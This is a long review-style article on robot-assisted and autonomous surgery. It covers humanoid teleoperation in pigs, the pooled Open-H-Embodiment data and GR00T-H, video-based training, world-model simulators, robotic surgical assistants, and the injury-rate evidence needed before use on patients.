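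More recordings stopped the policies from wandering off or freezing, but errors in depth still spoiled 20–35% of attempts with the full dataset. When the team removed the blue surgical drape, so that the room showed behind the silicone, the best policy's success rate fell from 75% to 50%, and two of the others fell to 10%. So just under an hour of demonstrations was enough for one easy movement in a familiar setting. The San Diego recordings cover a far more varied procedure, and each new pig would change the scene more than removing the drape did.

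The most useful part of the pig recordings is probably the 55 minutes of peeling. The surgeon follows the boundary between two organs and repeats similar movements many times, so a policy already trained on other surgical data might learn something from it. Software could also use the recordings to learn how the robot behaves in a breathing animal, for example how far the tip actually moves after a given command. Learning this requires no surgical judgement and would help whether a person or a policy was in control.

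A policy couldn't learn from these recordings how to clip the duct and artery, aim the camera or hold tissue aside, because people did nearly all of this by hand. The two pigs provide only two examples of deciding that the critical view was complete, which is too few to learn how much anatomy varies. The team would also have no good way to test the policy, because keeping one pig for testing would leave only one gallbladder to train on.

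The San Diego team's training exercises may have produced more data than its operations. Surgeons spent a total of about 112 minutes on the humanoid in the peg exercise. The ring exercise added at least 45 minutes, or about 134 if all six trials the team reports per person were on that robot. About 30 people repeated the same tasks in these sessions, which makes the sessions better material than the operations for training a first policy, though only for moving rings and pegs. The team doesn't report whether it saved the movements from these sessions either.

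Michael Yip, whose laboratory built the system, thinks collecting enough data on surgical robots would take too much labour and money. UC San Diego's *The Robot Will See You Now* describes his alternative of giving surgical robots arms and hands like those of industrial humanoids, so they can benefit from the much larger amount of data those humanoids produce.

This is plausible for jobs such as handing over instruments, which a robot would do in much the same way in a hospital as in a factory. It is less convincing for keyhole work through a trocar, because recordings of a humanoid packing boxes don't show anything similar, or how a gallbladder separates from a liver. Training data for that work still has to come from surgical recordings, which is why Nelson and colleagues combined recordings from many laboratories.

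## What pooled surgical data have achieved

Surgeons using robots in hospitals make more movements in a day than researchers have ever collected, but very few recordings of those movements reach anyone who wants to train a policy. In April 2026, more than 50 institutions pooled their recordings. A model trained on the pool does better than competing models on laboratory tasks but is still far from reliable enough for surgery.

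### Who holds the recordings

R&D World reported in 2026 that Intuitive has more than 12,000 robots in hospitals and that surgeons use them for about 8,700 operations a day. If each operation involves an hour at the console, surgeons teleoperate for 8,700 hours a day, eleven times the total length of the pooled data.

Da Vinci robots have been able to export these movements since at least 2008, when DiMaio and Hasser's *The da Vinci Research Interface* described a live stream of everything the hand controllers, instrument arms, buttons and pedals do while a surgeon operates on a patient. Outside researchers needed a partnership with Intuitive, the manufacturer, to use it. Intuitive now lists kinematic data among the usage data it may collect from its surgical systems. Its Case Insights product uses video and kinematic data to analyze operations for surgeons afterwards.

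The *SurgVIL* team blames regulation and robot manufacturers for making kinematic data hard to get out of hospitals. Intuitive also has a commercial reason to keep its recordings, because it wants to build autonomy itself. In July 2026, the company published a five-stage plan that begins with "good data" and ends with supervised autonomy, and described more than 20 million da Vinci operations as its data foundation (Intuitive, 2026). It doesn't mention sharing movement recordings in the plan. Its researchers have also built a dataset that pairs surgical video with the reasoning behind surgeons' choices, which ordinary demonstrations lack.

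Intuitive has been more generous with hardware. Its foundation helps universities build dVRKs from retired da Vinci robots, and more than 30 universities had one by 2021, according to *The DVRK community* (2021). These laboratories can record anything they do with the robots, but they have no patients, so they mostly record work on rubber pads and meat.

### 780 hours, mostly from one company

For over a decade, the main public dataset of surgical movements was JIGSAWS, which has about 3 hours of da Vinci recordings. The Johns Hopkins gallbladder collection, with about 20 hours, was the largest from a single type of robot. Nelson and colleagues' pool, Open-H-Embodiment, has 780 hours from 20 types of robot, and anyone can download it.

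| Setting | Hours | Datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations on people | 499 | 11 |
| Practice materials on a bench | 119 | 57 |
| Computer simulation | 84 | 18 |
| Ex vivo tissue | 75 | 27 |
| In vivo, apart from operations on people | 3 | 6 |

One British manufacturer, CMR Surgical, contributed 489 of the 499 hours of data recorded during operations on people. The data come from its Versius robot, a competitor of the da Vinci, and include 79 hours of gallbladder removal. So a manufacturer can release kinematic data from real patients if it chooses to.

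These recordings are harder to learn from than laboratory ones. One image is usually enough to tell what comes next in a laboratory task, but in a real operation the next movement also depends on what the surgeon has already done, the patient's history and the surgeon's preferences. Nelson and colleagues labelled 500 minutes of the gallbladder operations by hand, then trained software to label the rest. The software identified the phase of the operation correctly about 65% of the time and the surgeon's gesture 56% of the time, so anyone who trains on these labels will be using many wrong ones.

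The pool's 3 hours of in vivo recordings include only 28 minutes of dissection, all of it on the liver. The San Diego surgeon spent 88 minutes at the console, mostly dissecting. Recordings of those 88 minutes would add very little to the pool as a whole, but they would increase its in vivo part by about half.

The pooled data don't include the humanoid pig surgeries, and none of the 20 types of robot in the pool is a humanoid. Michael Yip's laboratory contributed about 2,000 recordings, totaling 5.2 hours, but they all show a da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK) working on practice materials. Half of that time is dissection and half is retraction, including 299 recordings of failed retractions.

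### GR00T-H

Nelson and colleagues used the pool to train GR00T-H, a large vision-language-action model, which takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They started from NVIDIA's general-purpose robot model, GR00T-N1.6, and trained it further on 601 hours of real surgical tasks from the pool. They limited the Versius recordings to about a fifth of the training so that one robot wouldn't dominate. Data were much harder to get than computing power. The run took 32 processors a day and a half, which is modest for a model of this kind.

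Engineers adapt GR00T-H to a particular task by training it further on a small set of recordings of that task. Nelson and colleagues did this for the *SutureBot* stitching task and compared the resulting model with two others. GR00T-N1.6 had no surgical training beyond the stitching recordings, and ACT, a smaller network, was trained from scratch on those recordings.

| Test | GR00T-H | GR00T-N1.6 | ACT |
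| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete stitches, out of 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average success on separate tasks, about 2 hours of recordings | 47% | 20% | 47% |
| The same, about 6 hours | 73% | 37% | 50% |
| The same, with an unfamiliar wound and lighting | 54% | 30% | 5% |

GR00T-H's five successes against ACT's none are weak evidence alone, since chance would produce a gap that size about one time in twenty, but the other rows make the difference more convincing. ACT also did worse here than in its original tests because the instruments had worn and the team had replaced some cameras since then. Its zero therefore slightly understates how well the method can work, but a surgical robot has to cope with worn instruments, and GR00T-H did this better than ACT.

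The team then divided the task of suturing pork belly into 29 small steps and tested each one separately, ten times. GR00T-H succeeded 64% of the time on average. It picked up the needle and tied the knots every time, but it opened the wound in 4 attempts out of 10. The two steps that involved cutting the thread worked in 2 and 3 attempts out of 10.

An average of 64% sounds closer to a finished suture than it is. Nelson and colleagues plot the results for all 29 steps and state the success rates of 18 of them in their text. Even if the other 11 never failed, and the robot got one attempt at each step, its chance of completing the whole sequence would be only

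$$0.9^2 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.0002$$

or about one in 5,600. Retries would raise this a lot for steps such as grabbing the end of the thread, which the robot can attempt again. They wouldn't help if it cut the thread in the wrong place.

The Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot made all 16 of its cuts successfully, so learned policies can cut in at least some settings. That robot was trained on thousands of demonstrations of one short procedure, and the clips on each side showed it where to cut. A thread is also much thinner than a duct. Nelson and colleagues suggest that GR00T-H has trouble because cutting is a quick, precise movement, and they propose recording more examples of the steps that fail.

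They also acknowledge that GR00T-H cannot detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves, and that nobody had tested it on living tissue when they wrote. NVIDIA has since released GR00T-H-N1.7, which is cited in *HumynexSurg-1* (2026), a paper on liposuction recordings. The results here are for the first version.

### Why it failed in Seoul

Yee and colleagues tried GR00T-H among other designs for removing a rabbit's appendix. It didn't complete a full approach in any of 16 simulated runs, while the small policy they chose completed 13. GR00T-H also matched the surgeon's recorded movements less closely, with an offline error of 0.184, compared with 0.148 for the small policy.

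The comparison was uneven because the chosen policy received the correct phase of the operation as an input and GR00T-H did not. The Seoul team's own policy lifted the appendix far less often when its phase information was unreliable, so missing phase information could explain much of GR00T-H's failure, though probably not all of it.

The scene was also unfamiliar to GR00T-H, because its surgical training used only real images and the test took place in a simulator. Most of that training came from robots with wristed instruments, while the Seoul instruments were straight. With only sixteen runs, the true success rate could be as high as 19%, which would still be poor.

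The result shows that a model with 601 hours of surgical training can perform much worse than a small one that has the right information about the task. Pooled data may still be useful for this operation, but testing that would require giving both policies the phase and running them on real tissue.

### Learning from video alone

Surgical video is much easier to get than kinematic data. The *SurgVIL* team at Johns Hopkins and NVIDIA tried to use it by estimating the missing movement data. Their software draws a computer model of the instrument over each frame and adjusts its position until the two match. The change in position from one frame to the next serves as the movement label.

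These estimates are rough. The position was off by 6.3 millimetres on average for a needle driver and 9.5 millimetres for curved scissors. The team therefore combined the video with accurate recordings of a robot working on artificial models, and gave errors on the video half as much weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{robot}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}}$$

One of the two test tasks was to cut a gallbladder's duct or artery after someone else had placed the clips. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts, first without the video and then with it. The π0 policy is a general-purpose vision-language-action model. In the abnormal gallbladders, the duct and artery had swapped sides or the dissection was incomplete.

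| Policy | Artificial gallbladder | Normal, ex vivo | Abnormal, ex vivo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | 80% → 85% | 15% → 70% | 15% → 50% |
| π0 | 50% → 65% | 0% → 35% | 10% → 20% |
| GR00T-H | 80% → 70% | 20% → 55% | 25% → 50% |

The improvement on real tissue is large, but the video was an unusually good match for the test. It came from the Johns Hopkins gallbladder collection, so it showed the same kind of specimen and robot as the test. The team used only the images, not the accompanying movement records. Hospital video of a living patient would look less like the test.

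The needle task is better evidence that video from elsewhere can help. When the team added 500 clips of surgeons picking up needles, taken from two public da Vinci collections, to the training data, average success rose from 21% to 50% on pig liver and from 14% to 28% on chicken breast covered in fake blood. Doubling the recordings of the artificial pad instead made the policies worse on pig liver, presumably because they became more specialised to the pad's rubber.

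Most of the improvement came from the estimated movements. When the team kept the clips but set all their movement labels to zero, the average improvement on the two kinds of tissue was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 16.7 with the estimates. The policy can learn from labels with errors of several millimetres because it learns changes in position, so a steady error cancels out, as it does when a da Vinci's measurements of its arm positions are off.

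GR00T-H's results in the table suggest that a large pretrained model does not solve the data problem. Although its training pool already contained the Johns Hopkins gallbladder recordings, with accurate movements, after further training on an artificial gallbladder it cut correctly in only 4 of 20 attempts on normal real ones. With the video added, ACT did better than GR00T-H on normal gallbladders and equally well on abnormal ones. The small set of recordings used last in training therefore matters a lot, even for a model already trained on hundreds of hours of surgery.

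Failures on the abnormal gallbladders are more worrying than a dropped needle. Policies trained without video sometimes targeted the wrong tube. This happened less often with policies trained on video, but even the best policies failed half of their attempts.

### Models that predict the next images

Researchers can also use video to train a world model, which predicts what the camera will see next. To predict well, the model has to learn something about how tissue stretches and how objects move when an instrument pushes them. It can learn this from video without movement labels.

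In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned such a model into a policy that predicts the upcoming images and the robot's movements together. They started from a general video model that other researchers had trained further on surgical video, then trained it on a limited number of recordings that include movements.

On four simulated tasks, the video training raised average success from 63.5% to 77.8%. A graph in the same paper shows lower averages, 50% and 62%, but a similar gap. The largest gains came on tasks that involved a lot of contact or two instruments. This is encouraging because both are common in surgery, but all the tests of task success were in a simulator.

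Nelson and colleagues tried a similar model, LingBot-VA, on a real robot. It did the worst of their four policies at stitching. Only 1 of its 20 attempts got as far as passing the needle through the wound, compared with 12 for GR00T-H. LingBot-VA had trained on 50 hours of surgical recordings instead of 601, so this wasn't a fair test of the approach, but the gains seen in simulation have not yet appeared on a real robot.

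World models can also replace the robot during testing. Nelson and colleagues trained one, Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, on recordings from nine types of robot. It takes one image and 12 small movements, generates the 12 images that should follow, and then repeats the process from the last image. A policy can be tested inside this generated video without endangering anything.

Scores from an earlier version for the dVRK agreed closely with success rates on the real robot. Nelson and colleagues used it to choose between versions of GR00T-H because, as in Seoul, error on recordings was a poor predictor of performance on the real robot. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026) describes a faster successor that runs in real time, and compares its scores with real results for six versions of three policies.

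Relying on these simulators for anything resembling the pig operations would be risky. Nelson and colleagues checked theirs over 72 generated images, about 7 seconds of video, while the first pig's dissection took almost 16 minutes. The images matched reality less well for tissue than for practice materials. Their measures compare whole images, so they might not detect an instrument a few millimetres out of place.

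The simulator also learned mostly from successful demonstrations. A model trained on few examples of torn ducts may generate a video in which the duct stays intact when it should tear, and a dangerous policy would then pass the test. Nelson and colleagues recognise the problem and call for more recordings of failures. The pool includes 299 failed retractions from the San Diego laboratory, but they are not on the list of recordings used to train the simulator.

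### Would humanoid recordings transfer?

Researchers can collect data from a humanoid without asking a surgical robot company for access, which is its main advantage as a data source. UC San Diego notes that specialised surgical systems run proprietary software. Nelson and colleagues list the G1 among the research robots that come ready for teleoperation and recording, whereas most of the laboratories that contributed to their pooled data had to build their own systems to record from medical devices. Recording patients would still require permission from both the hospital and the patients.

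The humanoid also holds instruments that surgeons use by hand. A policy receives only the laparoscope's picture, which looks much the same whether a robot or a person is holding the instruments. In principle, surgeons doing ordinary keyhole operations with ArtiSential tools could produce training data for the humanoid, and the humanoid could produce data for any robot that uses those tools. The Seoul team's clip-on device works with straight instruments, so someone would first have to extend it to measure the ArtiSential tools' bending wrist.

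The case for using the huge amount of non-surgical data that general-purpose robots produce is weaker. GR00T-N1.6 was trained on a great deal of such data, but it did worse at stitching than ACT, which was trained on none. The extra training helped only when the wound and lighting were unfamiliar. Policies trained on such data do work on the G1 for non-surgical tasks. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tests three of them on opening a fridge, carrying a cup and handling boxes on a conveyor.

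Sun, He and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *SurgVLA-Bench*, where they trained four general-purpose models on about 800 simulated surgical recordings. One model touched a marked spot with a heated instrument in 76% of attempts and clipped the correct vessel in 72%. None picked up a needle in more than 10% of attempts, and the best put gauze on a bleeding site in 2%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. So far, training on everyday objects such as cups and boxes seems to help a robot cope with changes in a scene more than it helps it handle surgical instruments.

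GR00T-H can work with different arms because it predicts how the instrument's tip should move, and each robot's own software works out the joint angles. Nelson and colleagues report that it beat GR00T-N1.6 on all three robots they tested. One was MIRA, made by the American company Virtual Incision, and the researchers had only 22 minutes of recordings from it. They describe all three robots as part of the training data, but MIRA isn't in their list of what GR00T-H trained on, and the shares in that list add up to 100%. If the list is right, pooled surgical data helped with a robot that wasn't included in the data, which is the best available sign that such data could help with a humanoid too.

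The humanoid's calibration is a bigger problem. GR00T-H has a separate final stage for each robot setup, even for two robots of the same model, because their cables stretch and wear differently. A humanoid would need one too, trained on its own recordings. Cables wear slowly, but the San Diego team recalibrated or moved its robot twelve times in two operations, and each time the relation between commanded and actual movements may have changed. A da Vinci policy might also command a bend beyond the 45-degree limit of the ArtiSential hinges, or a position outside the G1's reach.

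The San Diego operations amount to 0.2% of the pool, so even perfect recordings of them could hardly change what a model like GR00T-H learns about surgery in general. The humanoid is much more likely to benefit from the pooled data than to improve them.

The peg exercise would be a good way to test this without using animals. The pool already contains recordings of it from several robots, and surgeons have spent almost two hours doing it on the humanoid. If the San Diego team saved those movements, or recorded new ones, it could train three policies on them: one from scratch, one starting from GR00T-N1.6 and one starting from GR00T-H. If the GR00T-H policy did clearly better than the other two on the humanoid, surgical experience would have transferred from other robots.

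## Assisting the surgeon as a first autonomous task for humanoids

One of Michael Yip's goals is to build "the autonomous surgical assistant", a humanoid that would work beside the surgical team. UC San Diego says it could, for example, fetch tools and clean up the operating room. Liang and colleagues also plan to test humanoids on "more autonomous tasks", but don't name any. The *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) describes humanoids as logistical assistants rather than primary operators, with jobs such as moving equipment and positioning patients.

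### Why assisting might come before operating

Wang and colleagues argue that an assistant's tasks are more repetitive and less risky than the surgeon's. Repetition makes demonstrations easier to collect, since a row of stitches gives one example per stitch, while each gallbladder has only one cystic duct to cut. The surgeon also chooses the goals, so the robot wouldn't have to decide which tube to clip.

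Many of an assistant's mistakes are easy to reverse, but not all of them.

| Job | Likely mistake | Can someone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearing up after the patient has left | Missing or dropping an item | Yes, usually by trying again |
| Fetching and passing instruments | Bringing the wrong one, or bumping the surgeon | Usually, but a bump during a cut could injure the patient |
| Aiming the camera | Losing sight of the instruments, or pressing on tissue | A bad view, yes; damaged tissue, no |
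| Holding tissue aside | Pulling too hard, or letting go during a cut | Often not |

A robot assistant could contribute to an injury even if it only retracts tissue. A grasper that pulls too hard can tear the bowel or the gallbladder. Pulling the neck of the gallbladder in the wrong direction can bring the cystic duct into line with the common bile duct, which makes it easier for the surgeon to mistake one for the other and injure the bile duct.

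### A humanoid holds the endoscope

The San Diego team had a second humanoid hold the camera only briefly. In February 2026, Cho and colleagues at Johns Hopkins reported having a teleoperated G1 hold the camera for a whole procedure. A surgeon with more than 15 years' experience of this kind of work operated by hand on a human cadaver. The operation was a sphenoidectomy, which opens an air-filled space deep behind the nose by going through the nose.

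The team fixed a standard rigid endoscope to the robot's right arm and secured the robot to a chair so only its upper body could move. A trained researcher steered the arm with handheld controllers while wearing a mixed-reality headset. The robot had to bring the endoscope to the right place, hold it still while the surgeon removed tissue, then move it to show what the surgeon had exposed.

The team defined success as finishing the main steps with a stable view. The surgeon completed the procedure and noticed no drift or tremor in the picture. The team recorded video and interviewed the surgeon for about 30 minutes, but it reports no figures for force or steadiness and did not repeat the procedure with a human assistant. The surgeon called the robot's performance "better than what I expected, but nowhere near the quality" of a human assistant's.

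Distortions in the image showed that the endoscope sometimes pressed hard on the surrounding tissue, which would have been risky in a living patient. The operator could not feel this because there was no force feedback. The robot also held the endoscope in the middle of the narrow passage, where the surgeon's instruments needed to go, while a human assistant keeps it at the edge. Cho and colleagues think a different mount or robot position might fix some of these problems.

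The study shows that the G1's arm can hold an endoscope steadily enough for a surgeon to work. The researchers go too far in concluding that the humanoid form can meet the physical demands of surgical assistance. Those demands include controlling pressure, which the robot did badly, and the chair removed the problem of balance.

The operator supplied everything else by watching the endoscope's picture, anticipating what the surgeon would need and responding to spoken requests. The requests took practice because surgeons give directions relative to the patient, and the two first had to agree on what the words meant. The surgeon still thought that teaching the robot to move the endoscope by itself would not be very hard and would be "a home run".

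### Software that aims the camera

In *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated camera control for keyhole surgery, using an industrial arm instead of a humanoid. They trained the software on video of 109 gallbladder removals, 59 of them from the public Cholec80 collection.

The lack of kinematic data in Cholec80 matters less for this job because software can estimate the camera's movement from the video. When the camera moves left, for example, the whole background shifts right. The team used these shifts to label each camera adjustment with a direction, and grouped the adjustments into 12 recurring strategies, such as re-centring the view or moving closer.

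In use, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) looks at the live picture ten times a second. It outputs three numbers, $d_u$, $d_v$ and $d_z$, each of which is −1, 0 or +1, for left or right, up or down, and in or out. A conventional controller then moves the point in the picture where the instrument's tip should appear:

$$f_{\text{target}} = f_{\text{now}} + (s_u d_u,\ s_v d_v)$$

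where $s_u$ and $s_v$ are fixed step sizes in pixels. The controller works out how to move the arm while keeping the laparoscope's pivot at the trocar. The network can choose a wrong direction, but it can't command a large, sudden jump.

Surgeons tested the system in nine trials of stitching and dissection, on silicone and on stomach and intestine from dead pigs. A junior surgeon held the camera for comparison. The averages below are calculated from the individual trials.

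| | Junior surgeon | Software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance of the instrument's tip from its target in the picture | 137 pixels | 89 pixels |
| Shaking between one frame and the next | 1.6 pixels | 0.6 pixels |

The software did better on both measures in every trial. The first measure favours it, though, because the controller works by reducing that distance, while a person may deliberately leave the camera still. The software took about 7.7 seconds to bring a new target into view, longer than the human assistant, because a person can anticipate a large movement.

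The surgeon could correct the view by voice, so these were not tests of the software alone. When the lens got dirty, the robot withdrew the laparoscope, a person cleaned it, and the robot put it back, which took 25 seconds. That delay is acceptable between steps but dangerous while the surgeon is controlling a bleed. Zhou and colleagues have not yet tried the system in a living animal, where breathing would move the whole scene.

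### Holding thread and bowel

Wang and colleagues also tested their thread-grasping robot with a surgeon on suture following, which means pulling the loose thread taut after each stitch. Over five rounds of five stitches in silicone, their best policy, π0, handled 23 of 25 correctly (92%), compared with 75% in the laboratory benchmark.

The robot succeeded because the surgeon nudged the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as people do for a human assistant. A robot that assists can be less precise than one that operates, because its partner can adapt to it. In the two failures, the surgeon would have had to put down an instrument to correct the robot. At that rate, a surgeon would have to stop about once every 12 stitches, which would soon become tiresome.

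The robot also has to keep up with the person sewing. π0 took 6.6 seconds on average to reach and grab the thread, but another policy took 28 seconds, which is far too slow.

Retraction is harder because the Dresden robot, after grasping the bowel, has to wait for the surgeon to take hold of the other end before pulling. Mazza and colleagues gave the policy a separate small network for each of five phases, from waiting to maintaining tension, and another network to detect the current phase. After training on 120 demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on a plastic model, compared with 10 for the same policy without the separate networks.

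Two general-purpose vision-language-action models failed all 20 of their attempts. One, SmolVLA, moved erratically and dangerously towards the bowel, and the other often started pulling before it had a grip. By contrast, a model of this type did best in Wang and colleagues' study, where the models received the arm's joint positions and a view from a camera on the arm. The Dresden team gave its models only the endoscope's pictures and filled the input for the robot's own position with zeros. The missing information may explain much of the failure.

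The Dresden team's definition of success also leaves out the main danger, which is pulling too hard. Three people judged the final image of each attempt for a secure grasp and enough tension. The team set no upper limit on tension, so a pull hard enough to bruise living bowel could have counted as a success.

### Fetching, passing and clearing up

Humanoids have worked autonomously on the jobs furthest from the patient. In *RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a G1 fetched supplies such as syringes, gauze and instruments from one table and handed them to a person playing the surgeon. Learned policies moved the arms and hands, and a language model planned the order of the tasks.

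The planner keeps one list of what the surgeon has done or is likely to do next, and another of the robot's tasks. Conditions link the two lists. For example, the robot can fetch gauze early because it predicts that the surgeon will need it, but it may have to wait to hand it over until there is evidence from the cameras or the surgeon's voice that disinfection is complete. If the surgeon changes the order of steps, the planner keeps the tasks that are still valid and rewrites only the rest.

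The robot delivered the correct object in 14 of 15 trials with one item, and completed 6 of 7 trials with several. When the surgeon changed the order partway through, it succeeded in 13 of 16 trials, compared with 11 for a version that rewrote the whole remaining plan. A difference of two trials could easily be due to chance. The time saving is clearer, since the average delay for a new plan fell from 3.6 seconds to 1.2.

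The safety tests are less reassuring. A vision-language model checks whether the robot is getting too close during a handover, but it took 4.8 seconds on average to respond. An arm moving at 100 millimetres per second would travel almost half a metre in that time. A separate monitor of force and joint movement responded in 20 milliseconds. In tests where the cameras couldn't see the hazard, the system worked five times out of five with this monitor on and two out of five with it off. But a force monitor generally responds only after the robot has touched something, and even a touch on the surgeon's arm may be too much during a delicate cut.

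Clearing up avoids this problem because the patient and most of the staff have gone. In *ActOR* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a G1 found a bottle in a mock operating room and put it in a biohazard bin without human help. The bottle started outside the robot's view, so a wall camera located it. The robot succeeded in 14 of 20 trials. The vision software missed or misidentified the bottle in five of the failures, and the robot failed to grasp it in the other.

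In simulated tests, the robot completed 28 of 60 trials when a trial ended at the first failed action, and 50 when the software could retry or change its plan. Although 70% is a poor success rate for putting a bottle in a bin, a robot that drops a bottle can pick it up again, which is the main reason to start with such jobs.

### The San Diego laboratory's work on suturing

Yip's laboratory also works on autonomous surgery itself, mostly on handling needles and thread. In July 2026, the month of the pig study, *Reeling It In* (Huang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described a robot that retrieves a dropped needle by its thread. Grabbing the needle directly can pinch the tissue underneath, and the needle is sometimes out of sight.

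The software reconstructs the thread in three dimensions from a stereo picture and looks for a good place to grip it. It chooses the point with the lowest value of

$$0.7\,\ell - d$$

where $\ell$ is the length of thread between that point and the needle, and $d$ is the point's distance from the tissue, both in millimetres. A point 20 millimetres from the needle and 2 above the tissue scores 12. One 25 millimetres from the needle and 8 above the tissue scores 9.5, so the software prefers it despite the longer thread. It rules out points that might be less than a millimetre above the tissue, and parts of the thread where the reconstruction is unreliable. One gripper lifts the thread, and the two grippers then take turns moving along it to the needle.

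It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials in each of two simple arrangements, 14 of 20 when the thread was looped or tangled, and 13 of 20 when gauze and artificial tissue partly hid the thread. The grippers never pinched the tissue. The test was slightly easier than it sounds, because getting within 10 millimetres of the needle counted as success and the team used a manual method to order the points along the thread.

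In the October follow-up, *Live Thread Reconstruction for Autonomous Manipulation*, Huang, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) track the thread continuously as it moves. The robot picked up the needle in 14 of 15 difficult trials, compared with 7 of 10 using a single reconstruction, and tightened knots in 28 of 30. The team prefers this approach to imitation learning because engineers can set explicit safety limits, which are hard to impose on a network that converts images directly into movement.

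The needle retrieval in *Reeling It In* ran on a da Vinci Research Kit, and there seems to be no published case of the laboratory's suturing software running on a humanoid. Yip told Oitzman that he would like to take an autonomous procedure designed for the da Vinci, "basically copy and paste it", and have it work on a humanoid.

Copying the planning software to a humanoid should be fairly easy, because it calculates where the grippers should go and leaves joint control to each robot. But a one-millimetre safety margin offers little protection when the robot's instrument tip can be a centimetre out of place. The humanoid would first need software that tracks the tip in the camera image and corrects its position. Zhou and colleagues' camera controller may be easier to transfer because it already uses the camera image to steer.

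### A humanoid or a purpose-built arm?

One argument for a humanoid is that operating rooms already suit human assistants. The surgeon quoted by Cho and colleagues expected a humanoid to fit in easily, "because I've already integrated another human". Liang and colleagues add that a smaller robot would leave more room at the table and block fewer people's view. It could also do different jobs at different times of day, so a hospital could spread its cost across them.

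Liang and colleagues acknowledge that humanoids may be inexpensive partly because they haven't gone through the same regulatory and liability process as surgical robots. A version approved for use on patients would probably cost more.

For work at the operating table, the humanoid has several disadvantages:

- **Reach.** To get around the G1's short arms, Liang and colleagues suggest trying a humanoid of adult size, which would also be heavier and do more damage if it fell.
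- **Strength and heat.** Retraction means pulling steadily for minutes at a time. That is a bad match for a robot that San Diego's users found weak and prone to overheating.
- **Balance.** Zhang and colleagues report that standing on legs adds to the overheating and makes the hands less accurate, which limits their robot to fairly large objects. They suggest a wheeled base, though it would have trouble with narrow gaps and cables on the floor.
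- **Sterility.** Current humanoids have no parts that can go through a steam steriliser. Transparent drapes might work, but they could interfere with the sensors or the calibration.

Purpose-built arms avoid much of this. Cho and colleagues mention commercial camera holders, such as SoloAssist and FreeHand, that already keep an endoscope steady without fatigue. Their own humanoid, secured to a chair and using one arm, did the same job.

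None of these teams compared a humanoid with an arm on the same task, but arms did all the autonomous camera control, suture following, bowel retraction and needle retrieval. The two autonomous humanoids fetched supplies and cleared up, jobs that require moving around a room. Those jobs also need less precision, and a robot that carries wrapped supplies or cleans up afterwards doesn't have to be sterile.

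A humanoid's versatility is of limited use during a single operation. A humanoid holding the camera can't leave to fetch a clip, and after picking something up off the floor it needs fresh sterile covers before it can hold the camera again. A hospital that wanted both jobs done at once would need two robots, and a robotic arm would probably be the better choice at the table.

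## What would have to be shown before use in patients

A surgeon who operates through a humanoid still decides what to cut, so to show it is safe, its makers mainly have to show that it carries out the surgeon's commands accurately and does no harm when it breaks down. The makers of an autonomous policy also have to show that the policy chooses well in patients whose anatomy differs from its training data. The San Diego pig surgeries were teleoperated, so they can't support a claim about autonomy. The Johns Hopkins robot worked autonomously when it clipped and cut eight gallbladders ex vivo, but its results aren't evidence about humanoids because it isn't one.

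### A humanoid under a surgeon's control

The people who used the San Diego system rated its clinical readiness at 2.5 out of 5, and most of the fixes they wanted were engineering ones. A humanoid could also lose its balance with two instruments in the abdomen and drag them through the body wall, a hazard that a heavy surgical cart mostly avoids. Liang and colleagues used a harness as a precaution but describe no test of such a failure. Engineers could test it by cutting the power partway through a procedure, first in a bench exercise and then in an anaesthetised animal, and measuring the force on the trocars.

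Engineering tests wouldn't be enough, because a new machine can also change how well surgeons judge anatomy. According to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, surgeons injured a bile duct in fewer than 0.2% of open gallbladder removals, but in 0.5–1.5% of keyhole removals when that technique spread in the early 1990s. Most of these injuries happened because surgeons mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct. They were looking at a flat picture from an unfamiliar angle, and most had learned the technique in courses of one to three days.

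Surgeon-controlled robots may have caused a smaller repeat of this. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) studied patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. Bile duct injuries that needed reconstructive surgery followed 0.72% of robotic operations and 0.23% of ordinary keyhole ones. Sicker patients don't seem to explain the gap, because low-risk patients in the robotic group had more injuries than high-risk patients in the keyhole group.

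A study of 23,513 Mayo Clinic patients found the opposite, with injury rates of 0.65% with a robot and 1.02% without (American College of Surgeons, *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases*, 2026). Surgeons' experience is a likely reason for the disagreement. The Mayo researchers adjusted for each surgeon's caseload and learning curve, and *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, reports major injury rates of 0.0–0.1% among experienced robotic surgeons. If experience is the reason, a humanoid's first patients would probably do worse than its later ones, and a fair trial would have to include both groups.

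### What injury rate should a robot have to beat?

*Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies and counted 18,259 injuries in about 6.5 million operations, a rate of 0.28%. The operations took place between 1989 and 2016, and the studies defined injury differently.

*Contemporary Outcomes of Cholecystectomy* (2026) reports lower rates among Medicare patients in hospital, falling from 0.19% in 2011 to 0.12% in 2021. These may be undercounts, because Mullens and colleagues followed Medicare patients for a year and found a rate of 0.23% for severe injuries alone.

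A limit of 0.3% is a reasonable starting point, but it would be too high for easy cases. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives the rate of major injury as 0.1% in planned operations and 0.3% in emergencies.

### How many operations would it take?

If each operation succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of eight successes in a row is $p^8$. The exact two-sided 95% interval extends down to the value of $p$ at which this chance is 2.5%:

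$$p^8 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.63$$

The Johns Hopkins result is therefore compatible with a robot that fails more than one time in three. By the same calculation, the results of the two pig operations are compatible with a success rate as low as 16%.

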